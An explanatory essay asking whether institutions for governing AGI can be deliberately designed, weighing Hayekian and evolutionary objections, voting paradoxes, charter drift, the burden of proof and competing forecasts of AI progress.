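# Can institutions for governing powerful technologies be designed, and what would prove that a design works?

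## What it means to design an institution, and what aggregation is

Institutional design is the practice of writing down the rules of a public body, a market or a legal order before it starts work. People have applied it to constitutions, central banks, auctions and arms-control agencies. In the last few years, researchers, companies and officials have begun to apply it to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as people. In February 2026, the Meaning Alignment Institute brought 25 researchers to Paris for a day-long workshop on the subject (Klingefjord, 2026, *AGI Institutions Grid*). Mulgan (2024) argues in *Designing New Institutions* that the world lacks public bodies it badly needs, for AI among other things, partly because too few people have thought well about how to build them. Economists in the tradition of Friedrich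 Hayek doubt that anybody can specify a good institution in advance.

Suppose someone proposes a charter for a body that will control AGI, with a board, a voting rule and a list of duties. Its drafters promise that the body will decide well for everyone. That promise contains three claims: that the drafters can write the rules in advance, that people will follow them, and that following them will lead to good decisions. It is easy to argue for one of these claims and simply assume the other two.

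### Three claims in one charter

Drafters can write an institution's rules in advance, but no document covers every case. Hodgson (2006), in *What Are Institutions?*, points out that legal systems are always incomplete and rely partly on custom. Suppose a clause requires the board to approve every release of a new model. The clause doesn't specify whether a model counts as released when the company's own engineers start using it to write code. Somebody in the company will have to decide, and their answer then becomes part of how the institution works, although no drafter chose it.

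Whether people will follow the rules is a separate question. Hodgson writes, "Ignored laws are not rules," and gives the examples of speed limits and the restaurant smoking bans that many continental Europeans disregarded. Some rules need little policing. Drivers keep to the same side of the road as everyone else to stay alive, and would do so without the threat of a fine. Rules that people gain by breaking, such as tax law, need the most policing. The clauses that matter most in an AGI charter resemble tax law, because a company that must hold back a finished model while its rivals sell theirs loses money every week that it complies. So anyone judging the charter has to ask who would notice a breach and what they could do about it. The economic historian Douglass North described institutions as consisting of formal rules, informal norms and their enforcement, and a charter by itself supplies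 only the formal rules.

People can also follow a rule to the letter and still decide badly. The rule may give power to the wrong people, leave them ill informed, or combine their views in a way that loses what they know. One danger is capture, when an institution comes under the control of the people it should restrain, or of just one of the many groups it should serve. The familiar example is a regulator that an industry slowly wins over. *The argument*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, places capture much earlier, when the rules are drafted: "whoever writes the specification writes themselves into it". The essay supports this by asserting that every past answer to what society should maximise conspicuously served whoever proposed it, but nobody could show that. A narrower worry is reasonable, because a company that drafts the charter of the board that will oversee it also decides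 what the board gets to see, who may sit on it and what counts as a breach.

Some designs do satisfy all three claims. The usual example is economists' redesign of the National Resident Matching Program, which assigns new American doctors to hospital training posts. *How to build an institution* (van Basshuysen, 2020) describes three jobs the economists did. As designers, they turned policy goals into a formal model and worked out candidate rules. As engineers, they refined those rules with experiments and computer analyses. As plumbers, they put the rules into practice and fixed problems that arose. A charter for AGI usually includes only the designer's work.

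### Designed and evolved institutions

An institution is a lasting set of rules, roles and sanctions that governs how people or organisations act together. The term includes language and money as well as companies. Hodgson defines organisations as institutions with a boundary between members and outsiders, somebody in charge and a chain of command.

An institution is designed if somebody wrote down its main rules beforehand to achieve a stated aim, and evolved if its rules built up through use, imitation and selection, without one author or plan. The Austrian economist Carl Menger made much the same distinction in the nineteenth century. Kingston and Caballero (2008) compared several theories of how institutions change and found that some stress deliberate creation through politics, some stress spontaneous emergence, and others combine the two. The combined view fits most real cases, so it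 helps to place institutions on a scale from designed to evolved.

The common law is near the evolved end. English judges, and later American ones, built up this body of rules by deciding cases and following earlier decisions. Nobody planned its overall content, and Sanders presents it as the best example of what Hayek meant by an order that grows. But judges wrote each decision deliberately, and legislatures have often overruled the results. A spectrum auction, in which a government sells rights to use radio frequencies, is near the designed end. Economists write the bidding rules for one sale, down to what happens to a bidder who sits out a round. The US Constitution lies between them. A convention drafted it in 1787 with stated aims, but much of what makes the American system work or fail developed outside the text. The text doesn't mention political parties, and the Supreme Court's power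 to strike down acts of Congress rests largely on the Court's own 1803 decision.

A rule can be written down without having been designed. Hodgson (2025), in *Formal and informal institutions*, complains that scholars use "formal" for written rules, designed rules and rules with the force of law, which are very different things. Etiquette books, for example, contain many written rules that no one designed. An AGI charter could likewise record what careful companies already do, and people would probably follow it more readily than one that required something new. Conversely, even Hayek allowed, in *Law, Legislation and Liberty*, that an order nobody planned might rest entirely on rules made deliberately.

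An institution's place on the scale also doesn't determine whether it is good. Norman Barry's essay *The Tradition of Spontaneous Order* quotes Menger as saying that the common law had often harmed the common good, and that legislation had often changed the common law for the better. Menger judged a law by its usefulness, whatever its origin.

### Aggregation

Any body with more than one member needs an aggregation mechanism, a rule that turns many people's preferences or judgements into one decision. Votes, auctions and prediction markets all do this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* sets out the simplest formal version, in which each member's vote is +1 for yes or −1 for no. Majority rule adds up the votes and takes the sign of the total as the decision. Weighted majority rule first multiplies each vote by a weight, such as the number of shares the voter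 holds. Under a dictatorship, the decision always matches one particular person's vote. The same votes can produce different decisions under these three rules.

Suppose a board of five must decide what to do with a new model, and assume first that its members are expressing preferences. Two members prefer a full release, then a limited release to selected customers, then holding the model back. Two have the opposite order. The fifth prefers a limited release, then holding back, then a full release. If each member votes for a favourite, full release and holding back tie with two votes each, and limited release comes last with one. If the board votes on the options in pairs, limited release beats each of the others by three to two, even though no member's preferences have changed. A charter that says only that decisions are made "by majority" therefore leaves the outcome in this case to whoever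 picks the procedure.

A judgement can be mistaken in a way that a preference cannot. Suppose now that the charter permits release only if both the model's safeguards hold against people who try to misuse it and the company can withdraw the model if something goes wrong. The five members look at the evidence and reach these views.

| Member | Do the safeguards hold? | Can the company withdraw it? | So, release? |
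|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | Yes | No | No |
| C | Yes | No | No |
| D | No | Yes | No |
| E | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes (3–2) | Yes (3–2) | No (4–1) |

Every member has applied the charter correctly. Yet the board releases the model if it votes on the two conditions and draws the conclusion from those votes, and refuses by four to one if it votes directly on release. Scholars call this the doctrinal paradox, and the original version concerned three judges and a breach of contract. Christian List's review of the theory finds the same kind of problem in bodies from company boards to international organisations. Impossibility theorems show that no voting rule that meets a short list of reasonable conditions can avoid it entirely.

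Since judgements can be right or wrong, one can also ask how often a board will get them right. The Marquis de Condorcet worked out the basic answer in 1785. If each of five members has a 70% chance of judging correctly whether the model is safe, and they judge independently, the majority is right about 84% of the time, and a larger board would do better still. But if each member is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right about 32% of the time. And if all five simply vote as the same briefing from the company's safety team recommends, the board is exactly as reliable as the briefing. The number of members is therefore a poor guide to how well a board will judge until one knows where each of them gets their information.

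### Elicitation comes before the count

A voting rule combines what people report. Elicitation, the step before aggregation, means getting people to reveal what they want or believe, and counting the votes doesn't correct errors made at that step. *The argument* separates three problems: how preferences form, how to elicit them, and how to combine them. It criticizes existing work for focusing almost entirely on the third.

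A director may misreport their judgement because they owe their seat to the chief executive or hold shares that will rise on release. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes a case in which everybody wants the correct answer and still has a reason to vote against their own judgement. Suppose that release requires all five votes. A director with mild doubts about safety might reason that their vote changes the outcome only if the other four vote for release. If four colleagues have each looked at the evidence and found the model safe, the director thinks, then my doubts are probably wrong. So the director votes yes. If the others reason in the same way, the board can release a model that several of them privately doubted, even though requiring unanimity seems cautious.

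The way people are asked for their preferences can distort their answers. Companies train chatbots partly on human ratings, and *The argument* observes that people asked to compare two responses will prefer the longer and more confident one. The ratings therefore reflect this preference as well as what the raters would want on reflection.

How preferences form is an even harder question, because institutions help form them. Hodgson argues that living under a set of rules changes people's habits, which in turn change their aspirations. A body that had controlled AGI for ten years would have partly shaped the expectations of the public it consulted, so the public's approval would be weaker evidence of good decisions than it looked.

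### Four candidate governors

Proposals for governing AGI mostly turn on four kinds of body, which differ in whose views they aggregate and by what rule.

A company board aggregates the judgements of its directors, usually by simple majority with one vote each. Shareholders normally choose the directors, though some AI companies have given part of that power to a nonprofit or a trust.

A state aggregates its citizens' preferences through elections, then aggregates the votes of the legislators they elect, mostly by majority. Ministers or an agency would make the day-to-day decisions about AGI, and voters can influence the agency's officials only through the politicians who appoint them.

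A treaty body aggregates the positions of governments. Its rules may give each country one vote, require unanimity, or give a few countries a veto. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* judges that an international project would be less exposed to stalemate in the Security Council than one led by the United Nations, but also less legitimate.

A decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO) runs its rules and treasury as code on a blockchain. It aggregates the votes of its token holders, usually at one vote per token. Mulgan observes that blockchain organisations, which promised radical decentralisation, often produced new concentrations of power.

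If we treat company boards, legislatures, treaty bodies and DAOs as weighted voting systems, much of the difference between them lies in the weights. A nurse in Nairobi has zero weight on the board of an American company or in the US Congress. She is represented in a treaty body only through the Kenyan government, and she has a vote in a DAO if she can afford the tokens. AGI would affect her under any of the four. When an institution promises to decide well for everyone, she mostly has to rely on the people with votes to look after her interests.

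### Why AGI raises the stakes

Boards and legislatures have usually had time to notice and correct their mistakes. With AGI they may have less time. Noema's *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade* (2026) reports that the AI company Anthropic has released internal data on models that have begun to help build their own successors. A board might meet only a few times before a charter that suits one generation of models has to govern the next.

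Power over the technology is also concentrated among a few actors. In mid-2026, as Noema recounts, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Within hours the company disabled both for every customer. One government and one company made these decisions, and the customers had no vote.

Anthropic could switch those models back on, but some decisions can't be reversed. Once a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, anyone can copy them and nobody can recall the copies. Watney, in *A Long Sequence of Small, Correct Decisions*, wants institutions that keep mistakes fixable. For the board of five, that means treating its two possible errors differently. If it wrongly holds a model back, it can vote again next month, but no later vote can undo a mistaken release of the weights.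 A charter could therefore require four votes out of five for release and make delay the default. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that such lopsided rules favour one option over the other, and that this may be justified, as when a jury presumes innocence.

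## The case that good institutions evolve and cannot be specified

A rule that requires four of a board's five votes for release will work well only if its drafters correctly guessed what the board would face. Many economists, lawyers and political scientists doubt that drafters can do this. Alexander Hamilton asked in October 1787, in the first of the *Federalist* essays defending the proposed US Constitution, whether societies can establish good government by "reflection and choice" or must always depend on "accident and force". He plainly believed in choice. The legal scholar Sanford Levinson took up the passage in 2007. Law & Liberty's *A Love-Hate Relationship with Publius* recounts that he has also asked whether earlier choices now trap people, which political scientists call path dependence.

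Hamilton's two options leave out evolution. Those who say that good institutions evolve think that generations of trial and imitation usually produce better institutions than reflection does. They give several arguments, some of which support much stronger conclusions than others.

### Knowledge that nobody can collect

Friedrich Hayek's argument was originally about economic planning. In outline, Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, reasoned as follows:

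1. Using resources well depends partly on knowing particular circumstances, such as which machine is standing idle or which ship has room for more cargo.
2. Many different people hold this knowledge, it changes daily, and much of it disappears when officials turn it into statistics.
3. A central authority therefore can't gather it in time to use it.
4. So the people on the spot should make most of the decisions.

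People on the spot also need to know something about the rest of the economy, and Hayek thought they could learn it from prices. Suppose a tin mine closes. The price of tin rises, and manufacturers start using less. Some switch to substitutes, whose prices rise in turn. Thousands of people adjust in the right direction, although nobody ordered them to and hardly anybody knows the cause.

In *Law, Legislation and Liberty*, Hayek extended the argument from economies to whole societies, using two Greek words. A *taxis* is a made order, such as an army. Somebody arranges its parts for a purpose, so it can't be more complicated than its maker can survey. A *kosmos* is a grown order, such as a language or a market. It has no purpose of its own, and it can become far more complex than any one person could grasp. Hayek compared influencing such an order to growing a crystal. A chemist can't place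 the atoms one at a time but can create conditions in which they arrange themselves. This gives the chemist less control, because he can predict the general pattern but not where any particular atom will end up.

The best reply comes from Hayek's own book. The argument counts against directing people by specific commands, but Hayek still thought that people could improve an evolved order by revising its general rules. He even thought that law sometimes evolves into a dead end and needs a legislator to get it out. James Buchanan, an economist who studied how people might agree on constitutions, likewise held that people who live together must be able to choose their rules. Both men were therefore closer to Hamilton on constitutions than their reputations suggest.

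How much of the argument applies to AGI depends on what a proposed body would do. An agency that decided which uses of AGI to allow in every hospital, school and factory would need the kind of knowledge Hayek described. A board that decides whether one company may release one model mostly needs test results. Hayek granted that well-chosen experts may be the best judges of scientific knowledge, although someone still has to choose them.

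Prices are also much worse at conveying danger than scarcity. When tin runs short, the people who use it pay more. But when a company publishes the weights of a dangerous model, most of the people at risk are neither its customers nor its suppliers, so the company can ignore the risk to them without paying for it.

### Uses that nobody can list

Hayek and Buchanan trusted people to choose legal rules even though they didn't trust planners to run an economy. Devins, Koppl and colleagues (2015), in *Against Design*, think that this distinction is an illusion. A lawyer, an economist, a biologist and a scholar of business strategy wrote the article together, and they borrow their main idea from evolution, where a feature that arose for one use can later turn out to serve another. Feathers, which probably kept dinosaurs warm before they helped birds to fly, are the textbook example. Their argument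 goes roughly like this:

1. To design an institution for a purpose, people must know at least the main circumstances that will affect how it works.
2. Other people respond to any rule by finding new uses for it, and nobody can list these uses in advance.
3. The new uses change what the rule does, even if its wording stays the same.
4. So nobody can design an institution that will go on producing the results its designers wanted.

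A small example is the bootlegger, who profits from a law against selling alcohol. The main example is the Commerce Clause of the US Constitution, which gives Congress the power to regulate commerce between the states. In the early twentieth century the Supreme Court read this power narrowly, and in 1918 it struck down a federal law on child labour. In the 1930s President Franklin Roosevelt threatened to add sympathetic judges, and the Court gave way. By 1942 it let Congress limit how much wheat a farmer could grow for his own use, because many farmers growing their own wheat would together affect the national market.

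Congress used this broad reading in 1964, when it banned racial discrimination by private businesses. The Court had held in 1883 that the Fourteenth Amendment, ratified after the Civil War to secure racial equality in law, restrained only the states, not private owners. Congress therefore gathered evidence that segregation discouraged Black Americans from travelling, and defended the ban as a regulation of commerce. The Court accepted this argument for a motel near several interstate highways, and also for a barbecue restaurant in Birmingham, Alabama, that did little business across state lines.

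Congress had used this power to protect Black Americans in the 1964 civil rights law. Six years later it relied on the same power to pass the Controlled Substances Act, the basis of a federal war on drugs that fell hardest on Black Americans. In 2005 the Court applied the act to a patient who grew marijuana at home for medical use, using the same reasoning as in the wheat case. Other federal drug laws set a five-year minimum sentence for five grams of crack cocaine but required a hundred times as much powder cocaine for the same sentence. Police found it easier to arrest people who dealt in the street than wealthier people who dealt indoors. Devins and colleagues cite a 2003 report that Black Americans made up 13% of drug users and 70% of those imprisoned for drug offences.

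This is good evidence that a rule's function can change while its text stays the same, but weaker evidence that the civil rights rulings opened the way for the drug laws. In 2005 the Court relied especially on the wheat case, which came more than twenty years before the civil rights rulings, so the drug laws would probably have survived without them.

The stretching of the clause was also partly foreseen. The law professor Gerald Gunther urged the Justice Department to base the civil rights law on the Fourteenth Amendment, warning that using the commerce power would pervert the clause's meaning. Gunther didn't predict the war on drugs, but anyone who has seen Congress stretch a power once can guess that it will try again. Much of the harm also came from sentencing rules that Congress was free to change. In 2010, after 24 years, it cut the sentencing ratio between crack and powder cocaine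 from 100:1 to 18:1.

A second example is the rights of people accused of crimes, which judges strengthened to protect individuals from the state. Legislators responded with broader and more detailed criminal laws, and long minimum sentences let prosecutors pressure defendants to plead guilty. Plea bargains now settle about 95% of federal criminal cases, and a defendant who takes one never uses the protections that judges added to the trial.

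An AGI charter could drift in a similar way. Its drafters might let the safety board delay any release without giving reasons, with dangerous models in mind. A later chief executive might persuade friendly directors to use the same clause to hold back a product until a rival's contract expires, and the public would hear only that the company was being careful.

### Two senators per state

In 2016 the *Arizona State Law Journal* published three comments on the article, followed by a reply. In one comment, *On the Inevitability of “Constitutional Design”*, Levinson (2016) presumed that the four couldn't really mean that all design is impossible. Levinson and another commenter, Steven Calabresi, both gave the counterexample of the Senate, where each state still has the two senators the Constitution gives it.

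Calabresi (2016), in *Friedrich A. Hayek, the U.S. Constitution, and Institutional Design*, lists other exact rules that Americans still follow. A president must be at least 35, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses. Because voters choose the House, the Senate and the president on different schedules, a political movement has to keep winning for several years before it controls all three. Calabresi accepts what *Against Design* says about the Commerce Clause and due process, but attributes it to their vague wording. When drafters write a vague clause, they leave its meaning to later judges, whose rulings develop into a body of law, so the same document contains both planned and grown order.

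Drafters can limit how much of a rule is open to interpretation. A charter that requires approval for every "release" depends on a vague term, while "four of the five directors must vote yes" is much more precise.

Devins and colleagues reply in *Still against design* (2016) that they never expected the Constitution's words to disappear. They concede that the two-senators rule survives, but say it no longer does what its designers expected. Hamilton argued in *Federalist* No. 27 that the Senate would dampen "the spirit of faction". They write that the rule now feeds faction by steering a disproportionate share of federal spending to small states, and conclude that "there is no fix."

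The example doesn't fit their argument as well as they suppose. In Federalist No. 27, Hamilton expected a calmer Senate because state legislatures would choose the senators with care. The Seventeenth Amendment gave that choice to voters in 1913. So part of the change came from amending the text, and Hamilton's prediction had little to do with the number two.

Whether an institution works also depends on whose purpose it is judged by. A column in Jewish World Review recounts that James Madison wanted to apportion the Senate by population, but the small states refused because they already had equal votes under the Articles of Confederation and saw no reason to give them up. Their purpose was to keep more power than apportionment by population would have given them. Judged by that purpose, a Senate that sends extra money to small states is working well.

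Calabresi's case is also weak where it credits the constitutional design with much of America's wealth and military strength. Canada and Australia became rich under quite different constitutions, and the survival of a rule about senators can't show what made a country prosper.

### Does the argument rule out better designs or only perfect ones?

*Against Design* alternates between a modest claim and a bold one. The modest claim is that nobody can design an "optimal" institution, which few designers would dispute. The bold claim is that designers can't know even the most important circumstances in advance, so every attempt to engineer an institution will eventually fail. A designer who only wants to improve on the alternative needs to worry about the bold claim.

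To refute that designer, the four would have to show that the future is so unpredictable that nobody has reason to expect one rule to do better than another. Ordinary cases suggest otherwise. The board of five, with independent members who are each right 70% of the time, will release about 16% of unsafe models under simple majority, but only about 3% if release needs four votes. The stricter rule will also hold back about 47% of safe models, up from 16%. A drafter can compare these numbers without foreseeing what the models will do. Drift could still spoil the comparison, for example if the directors came to rely on a single adviser, but the drafter would know what to watch for.

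The article's recommendations also assume that people can tell better institutions from worse ones. The four propose cultivating institutions instead of engineering them, and suggest that redundancy, diversity and resilience may help a system cope with surprises. A drafter could choose rules with those qualities, which would be a kind of design. They admit in a footnote that their argument "folds in on itself and threatens to destroy itself", because they can't know where their own theory will lead either.

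Leaving institutions alone also has unpredictable results. The four favour respect for established institutions, but these drift too, as the Commerce Clause did. If a company adopts no special charter for AGI, an ordinary board under ordinary corporate law will make the decisions, and the people who wrote that law foresaw AGI even less than today's drafters do. New rules have sometimes done better than old ones. Some evidence for this comes from a study of the German territories where French armies imposed reforms after the Revolution.

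A design can work well for decades and still fail in the long run. The Commerce Clause took well over a century to acquire its modern uses. People who use AGI to search for loopholes could find new uses for a charter's clauses in months, so its drafters should expect it to work well for a much shorter time.

### Designers who have other aims

Even a designer with excellent foresight may not want a good institution. Paul Pierson, a political scientist, made this part of his argument in *The Limits of Design* (2000). Pierson was criticizing scholars who explain an institution by the benefits it brings to the people who created it. His reasons also count against assuming that an institution works well for everyone else:

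1. Designers produce a good institution on purpose only if they want one, look far enough ahead and foresee its effects.
2. Politicians often have several aims at once, think mainly about the next few years and misjudge what will happen.
3. A badly designed institution improves only if people learn from its failures or if better institutions displace it.
4. In politics, learning is slow and competition is usually weak.
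5. So nobody should assume that an existing institution works well.

Canada and Australia both developed very differently from what their founders intended. Canada's founders had watched the American Civil War and wanted a strong central government, yet Canada became one of the most decentralised federations in the world. In Australia, power moved to the central government even though the founders wanted strong states. The US Senate was a compromise between states with different aims. The small states bargained for influence, and the large states agreed to this to secure a union.

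A company writing an AGI charter also has mixed aims. It may sincerely want a safe release policy while also hoping to reassure its employees, attract investors and persuade legislators that they needn't act. The charter can achieve those other aims on the day the company announces it. The safety clauses might not matter for years, by which time several drafters may have left. Clauses that would disadvantage the drafters themselves are worth identifying because they are the hardest to explain as publicity.

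The best reply is that rules can make up for some bad motives. Under the Twenty-seventh Amendment to the US Constitution, a change in Congress's pay takes effect only after the next House election, so members can't vote themselves an immediate rise. Drafters can likewise delay rules about other powers for long enough that they can't tell who will benefit. The philosopher John Rawls imagined an extreme version, in which people choose the rules of their society from behind a "veil of ignorance" that hides what position they will occupy. The veil would correct the drafters' motives, but *Against Design* fairly objects that people behind it still wouldn't know how the rules would later change.

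Disinterested designers have their own failings. Goodin (1997) observes in *On Constitutional Design* that political theorists have an undistinguished record of designing constitutions. Jeremy Bentham wrote massive constitutional codes, and John Locke drafted a constitution for the colony of Carolina with a hereditary nobility that never took root. The Philadelphia convention consisted mostly of politicians and lawyers with interests to protect, and the US Constitution they drafted has lasted far longer.

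### What selection keeps

Pierson's doubts about learning and competition are at least as much of a problem for people who trust evolution, because evolution needs some process that removes bad institutions and keeps good ones. The economist Vernon Smith, the third commenter on *Against Design*, describes such a process in markets. His *Design Is the Source of Variation; Selection Is the Filter* (2016) treats each new product or method as a trial that somebody designed. Customers decide whether to pay for it, and products and methods that lose money disappear. In the early 1900s Henry Ford's Model T competed with steam cars, electric cars and other petrol cars, and so many buyers chose it that livery stables closed. On this account people need both design and selection, because there is nothing to select until somebody designs a trial.

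Smith's filter works under demanding conditions. Buyers must be free to refuse, sellers must be free to fail, and a seller's costs must reflect what society gives up to make the product. Smith acknowledges that political favouritism interferes with these conditions, and that markets also depend on people who don't steal or lie. Unlike car buyers, who could compare a Model T with an electric car, citizens can't try out two legislatures and return the worse one.

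Hayek described a different filter for laws and customs. Groups whose rules make for a more effective order tend to prevail over other groups, so their rules spread. But a group can also prevail because its rules make it good at conquest, so this kind of selection favours strength regardless of how it is used. An empire that taxes its farmers heavily to pay for a large army may absorb a freer and happier neighbour, and its institutions will then govern more people.

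Rules can also last because nobody can remove them. Amending the US Constitution takes two-thirds of both houses of Congress and three-quarters of the states, and Americans have done it only 27 times. Equal representation in the Senate has extra protection, because no state can lose it without its own consent. The rule has therefore lasted more than two centuries without having to compete with an alternative. Because it is so hard to change, its survival is very little evidence that it works well.

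An institution's survival is better evidence of its quality when the people it harms can leave or replace it, when failures are common enough to learn from, and when its leaders can't block rivals. Competition between AI companies may not meet these conditions. Suppose two companies start at the same size. One follows a careful charter and grows by 50% a year. The other releases everything at once and doubles every year. After five years the careless company is about four times as large, and new founders looking for a model will probably copy its charter. An accident could change their minds, but only if it happened early and was small enough that people could still learn from it.

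People who defend evolved institutions also need a way to tell which changes are improvements. Cato Unbound, introducing a debate on Hayek, notes that we seem to need a standard from outside the spontaneous order to separate good changes from bad. Menger had already supplied one when he judged laws by their usefulness. Anyone who adopts his standard has to examine each institution's results and can no longer treat its long history as proof that it is useful.

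Even an institution that served people well in the past may have depended on conditions that AGI would remove. *Liberty by design* argues that many checks on power work only because organisations employ human beings. An employee may refuse an illegal order, or carry it out and later tell the press. No one had to write these checks into a constitution, because rulers could not govern without human staff. A fully automated agency would keep the same written rules but have no employees who might refuse an order or go to the press.

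### Law written ahead of the technology

Gregory Dickinson, a law professor, applies several of these ideas directly to AI. In Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, the main danger comes from hasty legislation, and the remedy is to rely on general law that already exists. The argument has four premises:

1. People tend to greet a new technology with wonder and then with fear, and legislators act on the fear.
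2. Legislators can't predict how the technology will develop, and the companies they want to regulate are the best organised to influence them.
3. Rules about a particular technology soon go out of date, and cumbersome procedures discourage agencies from updating them.
4. General law on fraud, contracts, injury and crime already covers most harms, and judges can adapt it case by case.

Dickinson concludes that changes to the law in response to technology should be rare, modest and general. He traces the pattern of fear and legislation from the printing press through elevators to chatbots, and notes that members of a single US Congress proposed more than 150 bills on AI.

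This argument is convincing for many harms. If a chatbot falsely reports that a shopkeeper has a conviction for theft, a court can start from existing defamation law and ask who published the statement and whether they took reasonable care. A statute written around the chatbots of 2023 would probably be a hindrance by now. *Against Design* cautions, however, that judge-made law shares some of the faults of legislation, because a judge's ruling also binds people who weren't part of the case.

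The best reply to Dickinson is that case-by-case law mostly develops after somebody has suffered harm and gone to court. That works when harms are fairly small, happen often and can be put right with money. If a model helped someone start an epidemic, the company might not have enough money to compensate the victims, and the court couldn't recall weights that thousands of people had already copied. Noema reports that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, warned in June 2026 that AI capabilities are growing exponentially while policy moves at its usual speed. Dickinson could rightly answer that rapid progress also makes detailed rules obsolete sooner. But legislators can give a body the power to stop a release without specifying which technical features it should look for. This would avoid much of the problem of outdated rules, although companies would still have a strong incentive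 to try to capture the body.

A related objection is that people who design institutions from first principles miss details that matter for a particular technology. The tools that could keep a technology safe depend on what it is, how easily others can reproduce it and who profits from it. Inspectors can look for a uranium enrichment plant, which is large and needs specialised equipment, but they would have much more trouble finding a copied set of model weights on a hard drive. A designer who took the rules for nuclear inspection and changed only the terminology would produce a charter that looked thorough but failed to account for copied weights. The economist Glen Weyl makes a similar complaint in his attack on technocracy, about experts who leave out what other people know.

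This objection applies to some parts of a charter more than others. Test procedures, security rules and the definition of a release depend on the technology, and drafters would need help from engineers and people who have run drug approval or export licensing. A rule that directors may not hold shares in the company would make sense whether the company built reactors or language models. The drafters could put rules like this one in the charter and leave the technical details to a schedule that the board must revise before each new model.

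## Setting the burden of proof

Suppose a company publishes a charter that creates a safety board, requires four of five directors to approve a release, and bans directors from holding shares. A critic objects that nobody has shown that such a board works, and the drafters answer that nobody has shown it would fail. Both are right, and better evidence may be years away. Until then, the side that carries the burden of proof, which is the duty to produce evidence, loses the argument. The standard of proof is how strong the evidence must be for a claim to be accepted. In an English criminal trial, the prosecution carries the burden and must make the court sure of guilt, while the claimant in a civil suit only has to show that the claim is more likely true than not.

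### The case against the designer

Many safety regulators already put the burden of proof on whoever introduces something new. A drug company must show that its product is safe before selling it. Environmentalists who met in 1998 made this a general principle in the Wingspread Declaration. They wrote that the proponent of an activity that threatens health or the environment, rather than the public, should bear the burden (the Cato Institute's *Paralyzing Principle* reproduces the declaration). Sachs, a law professor, would apply the principle to industrial chemicals through a licensing system.

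In *Precautionary Constitutionalism*, the legal scholar Adrian Vermeule finds the same reasoning in two centuries of argument about constitutions. He makes the strongest case he can for it before rejecting it as a general policy. David Hume advised that in designing a government, "every man ought to be supposed a knave". This advice makes sense even if most people are honest. Suppose that a knave in office does ten times as much harm as an honest official does good. If one official in ten is a knave, officials do slightly more harm than good overall. Drafters who don't know how many knaves will seek office should therefore plan for many.

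The people who write a company's AGI charter may favour themselves, and they also hold most of the evidence about it. If outsiders had to prove the charter defective, the company could win the argument by keeping its records private.

Some mistakes would also be impossible to correct. Plutarch tells of Publicola, a Roman consul who let anyone kill a would-be tyrant without trial, provided the killer could prove the plot afterwards. Publicola reasoned that a tyrant who succeeded would be too powerful to put on trial. Similarly, a body that controlled AGI could become too powerful for courts or voters to restrain, and proving its faults would then do little good.

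Finally, nobody has a record of such bodies from which to estimate how often they go badly wrong. Vermeule compares political disasters to financial crashes, which are rare but more common than a bell curve would predict. A drafter who estimated the risk from the ordinary troubles of company boards could therefore underestimate it, like a banker who had seen only calm markets.

### The case for sharing the burden

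People who want to be cautious often disagree about which design is safer. At the Philadelphia convention, Edmund Randolph opposed having a single president as "the foetus of monarchy", while James Wilson thought a single president was the best safeguard against tyranny. People can disagree in the same way about whether a state agency should be able to halt any company's work on AGI. Some fear giving an agency that power, while others fear what a company could do if no agency had it. Each side can demand that the other prove its arrangement safe.

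Sunstein's *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003) argues that a strong burden of proof on whoever creates a risk would forbid every option, because doing nothing creates risks too. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to wait for good institutions to evolve. Defenders of the common law can at least point to centuries of cases, but no institution has evolved for AGI, and an ordinary company board has no record of governing it either.

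In *Optimizing Constitutionalism*, Vermeule sorts the objections to constitutional precautions into four groups, and each has a version for AGI. A precaution may be futile because refusing to create a powerful agency doesn't stop a company from gathering power. It may reduce one danger while increasing another, as when fear of an overbearing regulator leaves nobody to stop a dangerous release. It may worsen the very danger it was meant to prevent, if a company that escapes regulation becomes the tyrant. Or it may be unnecessary because people can fix abuses afterwards, though this objection is weak where the harm is permanent.

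In *Precautionary Principle vs. Expected Values*, Brian Tomasik concludes that putting the burden of proof on one side leads to extreme results, and that weighing the likely gains and losses of each option works better. Tomasik still expects this to justify a lot of caution with new and transformative technologies. The burden can reasonably be divided between the designer and those who prefer to wait. The designer should have to show that the rules do what the charter promises, and disclose who gains from them. Anyone who prefers to wait should have to explain what will govern AGI in the meantime and why that would do no worse. If neither can show much, the decision has to rest on how likely such designs are to work and how much harm each kind of mistake would do.

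### How much time there is

Institutions evolve by trial and error, which takes time. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warns that AI will bring challenges on a timescale far shorter than human institutions are designed for. On 10 November 2026, two groups published very different views of that timescale.

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), the AI Futures Project, a research group, expects that in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down substantially, a company would rather have its research done by AI alone than by the world's best human researchers working without AI. The group gives a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. Its main evidence is an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to. METR guessed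 that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration, from which the group infers that AI alone has multiplied the pace by 1.7. Less than three months earlier, under even its most aggressive model, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was less than 4%.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, also expect AI to keep improving quickly. But they think the slow pace at which people and organisations change will limit how fast AI transforms society. They see a growing gap between AI's abilities on tasks with easily checked answers and its abilities on open-ended ones. When they had frontier agents attempt open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers.

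Much of the dispute about capabilities concerns that gap. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), METR measured the pace of progress by scores on well-specified tests, where Kapoor and colleagues agree progress has been rapid. Anthropic also redacted the most important evidence from METR's report, so outsiders can't check how far the finding extends to messier work.

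Other evidence does point to rapid change in research itself. Inc. Russia (2026) reports on a letter from the UK's AI Security Institute to the prime minister, published on 30 November. In February, Claude models did most of the work in under 1% of Anthropic's research tasks, and by August they did so in 26%, under human supervision. The institute thinks progress could speed up considerably in 2027 but doesn't know when or by how much. The letter lists AI's difficulty in interpreting ambiguous results among the things that might slow progress.

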